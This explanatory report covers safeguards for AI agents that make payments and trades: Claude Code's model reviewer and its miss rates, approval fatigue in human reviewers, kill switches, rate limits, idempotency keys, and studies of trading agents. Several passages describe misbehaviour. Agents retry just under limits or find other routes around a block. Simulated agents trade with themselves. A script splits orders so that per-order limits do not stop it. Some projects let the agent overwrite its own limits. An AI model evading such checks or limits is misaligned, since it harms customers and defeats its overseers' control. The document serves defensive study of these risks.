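Anthropic uses a separate model to review the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because the second sample is small, the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

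The reviewer doesn't see the results of tool calls either, because these may contain text planted by an attacker. This is a serious gap for payments. If a user writes "pay the printer's invoice" and the agent reads $480 from the file but sends $48,000, the reviewer never sees the $480. The developer can fill the gap by having code give the reviewer the invoice total from the accounting system. The total is a single number, so it can't contain instructions.

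Models that look for wrong numbers can also raise too many alarms. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested whether models could find inconsistencies in the financial statements of 43 large companies, some with one figure changed. In nine of 14 test runs, the model flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct statements. One model flagged no correct statements and found every detectable error, but its detection rate fell to 79% when the figures were rounded as they are in real statements. Panda attributes the false alarms partly to the prompt, so a better prompt might avoid many of them.

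Adding more reviewers helps less than their individual accuracy suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI choose the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two reviewers with the same error rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

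```text
both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
```

If two reviewers are each wrong in 8% of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong in about 4.8%, and the second reviewer will repeat about 60% of the first one's errors instead of 8%.

Using models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found nearly equal correlations within and across providers. Neither study tested payment amounts.

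### A person

A person asked to approve an action can open the invoice, call the supplier, or ask the user what they wanted. But a person who approves many correct actions soon stops looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of individual permission requests.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automated review the default, but it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

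Approval fatigue is a strong reason to ask for confirmation rarely. The price-band example in the previous section had 10,000 calls, ten of them with hundredfold errors. A reviewer who looked at every call and caught 13.6% of errors would find about 1.4 of the ten on average. The check held only 35 calls, about eight of them errors. A reviewer who saw only those 35 would do better by finding two of the eight, and would have far more time for each call.

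*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar advice from Microsoft to send people only high-impact or uncertain actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and finds that reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky (a score of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Amounts are easier to agree on, since reviewers can compare a payment with its invoice.

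Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. For the 40 freelancers, it may therefore be better to have someone approve the list of payees and the total once, before the agent starts. Code can then block any payment that doesn't match the approved list. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) offers some support for confirming steps during a task instead of only at the end. In an experiment with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% preferred it. Those figures don't show whether people caught more errors.

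A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal, and planting wrong proposals that the software will block even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer who rarely rejects or edits anything may be careless, or nearly all the proposals may be correct, and the planted ones distinguish the two cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving people between tasks to limit fatigue.

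For large payments, the reviewer could type the amount from the invoice before seeing the agent's figure. Code would release the payment only if the two amounts matched. This takes longer than clicking OK, but the reviewer has to read the invoice.

### A fixed rule

Code can resolve many warnings without a model or a person. Suppose a refund tool has a soft block at $500 and the agent requests $620. The code looks up the order and releases the refund if the customer paid $620 and has had no refund. If the customer paid $6.20, it refuses. The code gives the same result every time, whatever explanation the agent offers.

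A model can sometimes help write such rules. *FormaFin* (2026) describes a small model that turns financial clauses into formulas, which a program uses to check other models' answers. The formulas caught 95.6% to 99.7% of wrong answers and flagged about 5% of right ones. When two versions of the small model produced provably equivalent formulas, false flags fell to at most 0.8%. A developer can review a formula once and reuse it, whereas a model used as a reviewer makes a new judgement on every call.

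Those judgements can vary. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) reports a model reviewer that objected to one correct item in ten and sometimes changed its verdict on identical input. The paper proposes running exact checks first, using models only where those leave doubt, and leaving the remaining cases to people. A payment tool could follow a similar order:

| Result of the check | Response |
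|---|---|
| The amount equals the unpaid invoice total | Code releases the payment |
| The amount contradicts the invoice or payment record | Code refuses it |
| No record exists, or the record itself looks unusual | A person decides |
| The amount exceeds a hard block | Code refuses it, whatever the reviewer thinks |

A second model could add objections in any of these rows, but it shouldn't be able to release a payment that the code has held. Its mistakes would then cause false blocks rather than losses. A fixed rule can't judge reasonable exceptions, such as compensating a customer with more than the original price, so a person needs to decide those cases.

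### What a refusal should tell the agent

As with schema errors, a refusal should state how the tool read the amount. For the $42 refund, the tool might return:

```json
{
  "status": "refused",
  "money_sent": false,
  "amount_read_as": "4200.00 USD",
  "reason": "The customer paid 42.00 USD.",
  "next_step": "Check the unit. One corrected retry is allowed."
}
```

The second line matters because an agent that can't determine whether the money was sent may send it again or tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

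The next step should depend on the cause. If the unit is wrong, the agent can reread the source and try again. If the price feed is down, changing the amount won't help, so the tool should return a time to retry. If the payment needs approval, the tool should confirm that it has notified a person and tell the agent to leave the payment alone.

Retries also need a limit. Anthropic's system returns each refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. A payment tool can allow fewer refusals, because an agent that gets the amount wrong again after seeing the record probably won't correct it by itself.

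An agent may also retry just under the limit or seek another route, so the limit must cover all routes to the same effect.

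## Kill switches, rate limits and reversal

Size limits, price bands and confirmations check the numbers in each action, so they can all miss a program that repeats an ordinary action thousands of times. Such a fault cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight's automatic router split incoming orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

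Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't have a second technician check the work, and on the eighth server the flag still activated Power Peg.

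Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but didn't pass this on to the router.

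The router made more than 4 million trades from 212 parent orders, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Other orders, meant for pre-market trading, had triggered the emails by reaching the same faulty installation. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

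Staff then searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

A partial rollback can cause the same problem for an agent. Suppose a developer changes a payment tool from dollars to cents and updates the agent's instructions to match. If the developer later restores the old tool but not the old instructions, the agent enters 48000 for the printer's $480 invoice and the tool sends $48,000.

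Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the Market Access Rule, the SEC (2013) announced.

### Ordinary orders and an absurd total

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have let nearly all of them through. Knight also had a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 orders had.

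Only the count and the total were plainly wrong. Each parent order led to almost 19,000 trades on average. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the total in the account that received the unwanted shares, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The final positions added up to $6.65 billion, so at the average pace the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

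ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) tells firms to add up the child orders and keep the total within the size of the parent order, to prevent such loops. A refund tool can similarly add up all refunds on a purchase and refuse any that would take the total above what the customer paid. This stops a loop much sooner than a running limit on the whole account, which has to leave room for a day's worth of correct refunds.

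### Limits on repetition

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires two controls on repetition. A message limit caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send. A throttle disables the trading system after a strategy has run a preset number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, part of the British rules for trading venues, also requires exchanges to limit the orders each member can send per second.

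A tool can count an agent's calls in the same way. A shop might allow ten refunds in any ten minutes and disable the refund agent when it requests an eleventh. The count should be stored with the agent's account, because a count kept in the conversation would reset whenever the agent restarted.

A system should count failed calls separately, because errors often come before losses. If Knight had set its router to shut down after ten "Power Peg disabled" errors, the router would have stopped before the market opened. Claude Code's limit on repeated refusals, described earlier, is this kind of check.

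The tool should refuse calls above the limit instead of queuing them. If an agent requests 300 mistaken refunds and the tool queues the excess, all 300 still go out over about five hours, ten at a time.

### A unique key for each intended payment

The simplest duplicate check looks for a recent payment with the same payee and amount. It wrongly blocks the second payment when a company owes a print shop $480 twice, and it misses a repeat if the agent rounds the amount differently the second time.

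A unique key avoids both problems by identifying the debt. For the printer's invoice, the procedure could be:

1. The company's code creates the key `invoice-7315-payment-1` from the accounting record.
2. The tool saves the key and the amount, then sends both to the payment service.
3. If the connection fails and the agent tries again, the code produces the same key. The tool looks up what happened to the first attempt and doesn't create a second payment.
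4. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the tool refuses the call and alerts a person.

The model shouldn't write the key, because it might generate a new one for each attempt. The key also shouldn't contain the amount. If the agent paid $4.80 by mistake and then tried to pay $480, a key containing the amount would make the second call look like a new debt, and the printer would receive $484.80. A genuine second instalment gets its own key from the accounting system.

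An idempotency key has to identify the action that was originally intended. Unique keys for child orders wouldn't have helped Knight, because its router created every child order as a new one. Keys also only prevent duplicates, so they wouldn't stop an agent from sending one wrong refund to each of 50 customers.

### Stop functions in trading

A kill switch is used when the source of errors is still running. Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation says a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset, though the firm doesn't need one button connected to everything.

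Cancelling orders isn't enough if the faulty program can immediately send new ones, so the futures exchange operator CME Group has a kill switch that cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones. According to its *Kill Switch*, the block takes effect in less than a second, although the cancellations can take longer. The switch doesn't cancel quotes that a firm has submitted in bulk, and it doesn't cancel any waiting orders while the market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens.

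CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes an automatic control for lost connections. If a firm's system sends nothing for longer than an agreed interval, the exchange sends a test message. If the system doesn't reply by the end of the next interval, the exchange closes the connection and cancels the firm's waiting orders, except those meant to last beyond the day. A normal logout doesn't cancel any orders.

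These controls differ in who can trigger them and what they do to orders:

| Control | Who or what triggers it | New orders | Pending orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle on repeated execution | A preset count | Blocked until designated staff re-enable the system | The firm has to cancel them separately |
| Article 12 kill function | The firm | Article 12 doesn't cover them | Cancelled |
| Exchange's kill function under Article 18 | The exchange, if a member can't delete its own orders, if there are mistaken duplicates, or after a suspension | Blocked if the exchange suspends the member | Cancelled |
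| CME Group's cancel on disconnect | A lost connection | None can arrive over that connection | Cancelled, except longer-lasting orders |
| CME Group's kill switch | Risk managers at the trading firm, its clearing firm or CME Group | Blocked | Cancelled, with the exceptions above |

A clearing firm guarantees another firm's trades, so it has its own reason to stop them.

Cutting a connection and cancelling orders are separate steps. CME Group can disconnect a firm that disrupts the market, but its *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that the firm's existing orders stay active unless the firm uses cancel on disconnect. A backup method of cancelling also has to avoid the fault that disabled the first. In the J-Com case, Mizuho's more direct connection was subject to the same fault as its first method.

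### How to stop an agent

The equivalent procedure for a payment agent might be:

```text
stop(agent):
    mark the agent as stopped, so that tools refuse its calls
    withdraw the agent's credentials
    cancel its queued and scheduled payments

    for each payment already sent:
        ask the payment service for its status
        if "pending":  request cancellation and confirm the result
        if "paid":     add it to the list for checking and recovery
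        if "unknown":  keep the money reserved and investigate

    give a person the list of unfinished tasks
```

The software blocks new calls before emptying the queue so that the agent can't refill it. Withdrawing the agent's credentials (the passwords or digital keys that let it use a service) is meant to stop calls that bypass the company's own tools. But some credentials keep working after withdrawal until they expire. If they last an hour, the agent may be able to keep making payments for up to an hour, so short lifetimes are safer.

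The stop procedure needs its own credentials. If it used the agent's, the second step would leave it unable to cancel anything in the later steps. Each agent should also have separate credentials, because Article 12 requires firms to trace orders to their source. If five agents share one key, a company can't stop one without stopping the other four.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes rollback and a channel for human takeover among an agent's basic components. Some products, such as Robinhood's agent accounts, already have a stop function. Customers who use one should still check for open orders, since disabling an agent doesn't necessarily cancel its orders.

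### Loss as rate, size and time

The loss from a repeating error is roughly:

```text
loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until they stop
```

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, making about 89,000 trades a minute and losing an average of $115 on each. At that pace, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This is a rough estimate, because more servers malfunctioned after the failed repair and the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed its positions.

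Suppose a refund agent sends $500 instead of $5 six times a minute. Each mistake costs $495, so the shop loses $2,970 a minute:

| How the shop stops the agent | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone eventually reads a warning email | 45 minutes | $133,650 |
| A person responds to an urgent alert | 5 minutes | $14,850 |
| The tool disables the agent after ten refunds | Under 2 minutes | $4,950 |

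Slowing the agent also reduces the damage. If the tool allowed only one refund a minute, the person who takes five minutes to respond would keep the loss to $2,475. An automatic limit is most valuable at night and on weekends, when even an urgent alert may go unanswered for hours.

### Trades and payments that can be undone

Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades. Nasdaq's rule covers trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", as quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). Under the *Clearly Erroneous Rule* of IEX, another American exchange, a trade can be cancelled only if its price differs from a reference price by at least 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares above $25 and up to $50, and 3% for shares above $50. These percentages double outside regular hours.

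The New York Stock Exchange's cut-off for Berkshire Hathaway, $603,718.30, probably came from the 3% threshold, because it is 3% below about $622,390, which was close to the price before the collapse.

The rule tests the price, so it gives little protection against a wrong quantity. If an agent buys 20,000 shares instead of 200 and pushes the price from $40 to $40.80, it has paid at most 2% too much and the trades stand. An older Nasdaq guide warns that a firm's claim that it made a mistake may not be enough to reverse a trade. Requests also have deadlines. An earlier version of Nasdaq's rule, described by FINRA, generally required a complaint within 30 minutes of the trade.

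Knight got little relief because the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, those where the price was at least 30% away from that day's opening price, according to a notice quoted by NPR (2012). The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. A wide threshold protects the people on the other side of the trades, who may already have resold the shares or made other trades that depend on them.

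Payments vary even more in how easily they can be reversed. A company can delete a mistaken store credit from its own ledger, as Bithumb did with most of its bitcoin credits. It can ask its bank to recall a transfer, but once the money has arrived, recovery may depend on whether the recipient cooperates and whether the money is still there. No bank or exchange can recall a confirmed transfer on a public blockchain, so Lobstar Wilde's developer could only have asked the recipient to send the tokens back.

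### A delay before the money moves

A company can make almost any payment reversible for a while by holding it before sending it. If the tool holds every payment for the same length of time and the company can cancel those still waiting, the formula becomes:

```text
loss = actions per minute × loss per action × (minutes until they stop − delay)
```

The loss is zero if the delay is longer than the time needed to stop the agent. The shop whose staff take 45 minutes to read the email loses $44,550 instead of $133,650 with a 30-minute delay, and nothing with a 60-minute delay.

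A delay can replace a better check because it gives the tool more information. The first mistaken $500 refund looks like any other $500 refund. By the eleventh request in two minutes, something is clearly wrong, but without a delay the first ten payments have already gone out. With even a five-minute delay, the same crude rate limit can cancel those ten as well, and the shop loses nothing.

People often notice large errors fairly quickly. The Mizuho employee noticed after 85 seconds, Citigroup's trader cancelled 14 minutes after selling began, and Bithumb's staff noticed after 20 minutes. A half-hour hold on Bithumb's prizes would probably have prevented the sales, as long as staff could see the pending credits. If the hold had also hidden the test-account credit that revealed the error, staff might not have noticed the mistake until the hold ended.

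A delay is much less suitable for trades, because the price can move while the order waits. It also annoys customers waiting for refunds. A company can limit the inconvenience by delaying only payments that are hard to recover, such as crypto transfers and bank transfers to new payees.

### The cost of stopping

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a later flight, and the company stops it after it has cancelled the old ticket but before it has bought the new one. The customer then has no flight. The agent could reserve the new seat before cancelling the old ticket, so that a stop between the two steps would leave the customer with two bookings.

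Stopping an agent between two trades meant to offset each other can leave it exposed to losses. If an agent buys $50,000 of shares and is stopped before it sells futures against them, a 4% fall in the shares costs $2,000. The European Commission's regulation requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind, and to test these arrangements every year.

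A rate limit can also stop an agent that is working correctly. Suppose a shop's correct refunds arrive independently, at an average of two every ten minutes. A limit of five would be exceeded in about 1.7% of ten-minute periods, or roughly four times in a 40-hour week. A limit of ten would be exceeded about once in ten years, and would let through at most five more wrong refunds than the lower limit before the agent stops. Real requests come in bursts, for example after a product recall, so the shop should test the limit on its own records.

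A partial stop reduces both costs. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* describes how a risk manager can stop one connection, one trading firm, or every firm that a clearing firm guarantees. ESMA expects some alerts to stop an algorithm for only one instrument, market or client. A company can block an agent's payments but let it keep reading records and answering customers. It can also limit a trading agent to orders that shrink an existing position, if code outside the model checks that each order does so.

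A partial stop is safer when the company knows where the fault is and other work depends on the rest of the system. If the cause is unknown, it is usually better to stop everything that can spend money. Knight's fault began on one of eight servers, but the staff didn't know which, and they made their repair on the other seven. The SEC concluded that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

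An agent shouldn't be able to lift its own stop. At CME Group, stops at different levels are independent, so a trading firm can't lift one that its clearing firm imposed. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* says only the exchange's trade desk can reset the switch on its futures market, but the block also ends when the system restarts for the next trading session. An agent's stop should survive a restart, which means storing it in a database the agent can't edit.

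Before anyone lifts the stop, the company has to find out which tasks are complete. If it stopped a run of 40 payments to freelancers after the 23rd, someone should compare the list with the payment service's records and correct any wrong amounts. The agent should then continue with the original keys, so that the tool skips the 23 people it has already paid.

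## Tests of these checks on agents

Researchers have only recently begun to test trading controls with agents placing the orders. Most published tests cover an agent's conduct or judgement, not wrong numbers.

### Trading agents under order limits

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built a simulated exchange and had two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, trade on it in 1,680 12-minute sessions. Each minute, the model received the prices on offer, its own open orders and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders. In half of the sessions, it had to buy 40 lots (units of quantity) cheaply. In the rest, it was a market maker, a trader who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

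The researchers compared three arrangements. The first limited only the account's total position. The second checked each order separately and rejected it if it was larger than about 20 lots (twice the quantity normally on offer at the best price), if it added a third price level on one side, or if it would trade with the agent's own waiting order. The third, the strictest, also capped the total quantity of the agent's waiting orders on each side at about 20 lots.

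Surveillance rules then looked for misconduct in each session. They flagged nothing in the buying task. These are the results for market making, where some sessions added a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the prompt:

| Model and prompt | Flagged, no limits | Flagged, limits per order | Flagged, total cap as well | Average lots traded, no limits | Average lots traded, total cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
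| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | Not tested | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, reminder | 2 of 30 | Not tested | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

In every flagged session, the agent had traded with itself. The limits reject such orders, so the zeros were guaranteed and don't show that the agents behaved better. A shop would make the same mistake if it capped refunds at $500 and then judged the cap by counting refunds above $500. The count would be zero even if the agent had sent $420 to customers who were owed $4.20.

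The limits reduced Sonnet's trading as a market maker by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the rule on price levels, 16 would have traded with Sonnet's own orders, and only nine exceeded the total cap, so most of the rejected orders were ordinary market making. In the buying task, Haiku completed roughly 60% of the order without the total cap and about five percentage points less with it.

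The reminder made Sonnet trade with itself less often and had no detectable effect on how much it traded. The reminder cut Haiku's trading by about a fifth without a detectable benefit. A developer who relies on such an instruction would have to retest it with each new model.

### Six small orders instead of one large one

Nandi and colleagues also wrote a script that placed six orders of 10 lots at one price, made a small trade on the other side, and then cancelled what was left of the six. The six orders made demand look stronger than it was, which moved the price in the script's favour. The per-order limits would have rejected a single order for 60 lots, but they allowed all six smaller ones. In 40 runs, the script's average profit was the same with these limits as with none.

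The total cap allowed only two of the six orders to wait at once, and the script then lost money. However, this result depended on how the simulated price reacted to waiting orders. The simulator measured the imbalance between buyers and sellers:

```text
imbalance = (lots to buy − lots to sell) / (lots to buy + lots to sell)
```

Other traders normally had 30 lots waiting on each side. Adding 60 to the buying side made the imbalance 60/120, or 0.5. The cap allowed only 20, which made it 20/80, or 0.25. The simulated price moved only if the imbalance exceeded 0.4, so the cap removed the script's whole advantage. When the researchers lowered that threshold to 0.2, the cap removed none of the advantage. When the price reacted more gradually and a program searched for better ways to split the orders, the best gain it found was 37% to 44% lower with the cap.

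The researchers ran scripts with legitimate tasks under the same limits. The total cap did not affect a small market maker or two scripts that buy a fixed quantity, but halving the cap almost shut out a large market maker. Another control blocked new orders when a trader had cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 orders in the previous half hour. With both that control and the cap, the large market maker lost about 14% of its trading in 12-minute sessions and 75% in one-hour sessions. A short test can therefore greatly understate how much legitimate trading a limit prevents.

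TradeGauntlet is only indirect evidence about numeric errors, because nobody entered a wrong quantity, price or unit. Its limit of 20 lots would stop an order for 10 lots mistakenly entered as 100, but not an order for one lot entered as 10.

### Safeguards in options-trading products

Wang and Saxena's survey of options-trading agents covers real products, although the researchers didn't run them. Besides the order limits and loss caps counted earlier, they scored other safeguards that matter for honest errors. A safeguard received full marks only if software or policy outside the model enforced it and the agent couldn't clear it:

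| Safeguard | Systems with full marks |
|---|---|
| Monitoring with a kill switch | 5 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Limits on positions or total exposure | 3 of 26 |
| Handling of stale data, sudden price jumps and trading halts | 0 of 26 |

The earlier count of 10 systems with an enforced order limit includes some whose only limit is mandatory approval by a person, so fewer than 10 have a numeric limit. Three of the 10 are broker interfaces. Interactive Brokers' and TradeStation's appear to qualify only because the customer must approve each order, while tastytrade's appears to qualify through a numeric cap.

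Some projects have limits that the agent can change or ignore. OpenProphet keeps all its limits in one place, where the agent can overwrite them with a single call. In tasty-agent, the rule requiring confirmation is only in a prompt, and by default the order tool places the trade on the first call. The little-used alpaca-options-agent has a much safer design, in which ordinary code screens each trade first and the model can only decline trades that the code has approved.

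The survey found missing safeguards, but Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent. One person and language models did the scoring, and nobody measured how often independent scorers would agree.

### Limits outside the model in a simulated crash

The case for keeping limits outside the model comes partly from an earlier paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). It introduced the FARSIGHT rating framework, rated 15 academic designs for trading agents, and inspected the code of the seven that had published it. None of the seven enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set loss) outside the model. The QuantAgent paper described a stop-loss that its published code didn't contain. None of the seven can send orders to a broker by itself, so the missing limits become dangerous only when someone connects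 one of these agents to a broker.

Wang and Saxena then tested such limits in a simulated market. They asked three models what they would do with 300 shares at various prices, and had hundreds of simulated agents buy and sell with the same probabilities. In one test, a large sale by an outsider pushed the price down by 9.2%. These are the results with 400 agents that traded as a DeepSeek model had:

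| Control | Deepest fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 17.3% |
| Exchange pauses modelled on Limit Up-Limit Down | 12.9% |
| A ten-minute freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 9.2% |
| A 300-share cap, and a halt for any agent that has lost 3% | 9.2% |

A limit's effect depended heavily on what it did after it triggered. When the software sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss instead of halting the agent, the sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds. In 400 of 450 simulated shocks, the price fell by more than half.

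The freeze also had false alarms. In a calm hour, it stopped the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, and agents modelled on a Gemini model 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The agents in these tests sold the number of shares they meant to sell, so the experiment supports using limits outside the model to guard against bad judgement, but provides little evidence on whether such limits catch wrong numbers.

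### A proof that an order obeys a limit

Rashie's proposal to check trades by formal proof offers a stronger guarantee than a simulation can, but a narrow one. Suppose a firm has $1,000,000 of available capital, a rule against trades above 10% of it, and an agent that requests an $80,000 trade. The software asks Lean to prove this statement:

```text
80,000 ≤ 0.10 × 1,000,000
```

Lean can prove it, so the trade goes ahead. A request for $800,000 would fail.

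The proof doesn't show that the inputs are right. If the capital figure arrives in cents, as 100,000,000, the limit becomes 10,000,000, and Lean will correctly prove that an $8,000,000 trade is within it. If the agent meant to trade $8,000 but added a zero, the $80,000 order would also get a valid proof.

The model can also mistranslate the rule from English. If it wrote 10 instead of 0.10, the result would still be valid Lean code. Rashie identifies translation as the system's main vulnerability, chiefly because an attacker could manipulate it. A person should therefore test the translated rule with a few amounts just above and below the intended limit.

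No measurement of trading errors supports the proposal yet. Its figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access permissions. Rashie plans to compare Lean's checks of logged actions with human reviewers' judgments, but reports no results.

### Planting errors in correct calls

A developer can measure a numeric check directly by planting known errors in calls that were originally right. For a payment tool, the procedure could be:

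1. Collect logged payments that someone has matched to their invoices. Leave out any that the developer used to set the check's thresholds.
2. Restore the balance, payment history and invoice records as they stood just before each payment.
3. Replace the payment service with a stand-in that records requests but sends no money.
4. Send each correct call unchanged, then send altered copies with one kind of error at a time.

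The alterations should cover the ways in which numbers go wrong. For the printer's $480 invoice, number 7315, they might be:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Multiply the amount by 10, 100 and 1,000 | 4,800, 48,000 and 480,000 |
| Divide it by the same factors | 48, 4.80 and 0.48 |
| Swap two fields | Amount 7315, invoice number 480 |
| Change the unit | 480 euros instead of dollars |
| Remove the reference data | 48,000 while the invoice total is unavailable |
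| Repeat the call | The correct payment sent twice, then 50 times |

The test should include repeated calls because agents sometimes pay twice. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), 175 of 960 payment runs failed, and a duplicate payment was the main failure in 55 of those. Sellers sometimes tricked agents into paying again, so the figure doesn't show how often agents pay twice without being tricked.

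A developer who starts from correct calls knows which altered calls are wrong without judging each one. A few alterations change nothing, such as swapping price and quantity in an order for 5 shares at $5, and the developer should discard them. Similarly, the benchmark *SSCBench* (2026) adds a fault to an agent's task only if the agent first solved the task without it.

The altered calls should pass through the same code as real ones. Testing the check on its own would have missed the fault at Webull, where the limits existed but the code for option orders never applied them. Calls that test a running limit also have to span more than the limit's period, or the test will have the same problem as TradeGauntlet's 12-minute sessions.

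### Catch rates, false blocks and the largest loss

The developer should report the catch rate for each kind of error, the share of unaltered calls that the check stopped, and the delay. The delay includes the time the check adds to every call and the time a wrongly stopped payment waits for a person to review it. For errors the check missed, the most useful figure is the largest loss.

*ActWithin* (2026) compares a cap on the amount of replacement payments with a cap on their number, using one fixed set of eight delegated payments. The cap on number reduced the worst-case total of wrong payments by 13.7%, from 93,962 to 81,056 units of a test currency.

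An average catch rate can hide a serious gap. Suppose a payment tool compares each amount with the invoice total, ignores differences under $50, and refuses to pay if the total is missing. One euro is worth $1.20. The results below are invented:

| Planted error | Calls tested | Stopped | Catch rate | Largest loss that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount × 10 | 1,000 | 988 | 98.8% | $49.50 |
| Amount × 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | None |
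| Amount × 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | None |
| Amount and invoice number swapped | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | None |
| Euros instead of dollars | 1,000 | 760 | 76% | $49.80 |
| Amount × 100, invoice total missing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | None |
| Correct payment sent twice | 100 | 0 | 0% | $18,400 |
| All errors | 6,100 | 5,748 | 94.2% | $18,400 |

The tool missed every duplicate payment, because the second payment matches the invoice as well as the first does. Its catch rate still averaged 94.2%, because the developer tested few duplicates. With 1,000 of them, the average would fall to 82.1%, which still wouldn't reveal the cause. Requiring the invoice to be unpaid would catch them. The currency error has the second-lowest catch rate, but fixing it can wait because it never costs more than $50.

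In this invented test, the tool also stopped four of the 1,000 unaltered payments, which waited a median of five hours for a person to review them. It added 0.3 seconds to the others. Counts like these would give error rates without assuming that amounts are normally distributed, as the earlier calculation for a log-ratio check did.

If a check catches all n errors planted in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A check that catches all of 100 errors could therefore have a true miss rate of about 3%, and one that catches all of 1,000 could have a rate of about 0.3%. The rule assumes independent cases, so 1,000 copies of bills from the same three suppliers are weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated bills.

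The developer should also compare the check with one that stops the same number of calls at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* reports on a monitor that reduced wrong answers mainly by withholding answers and did no better than withholding the same number at random.

### The nearest published tests

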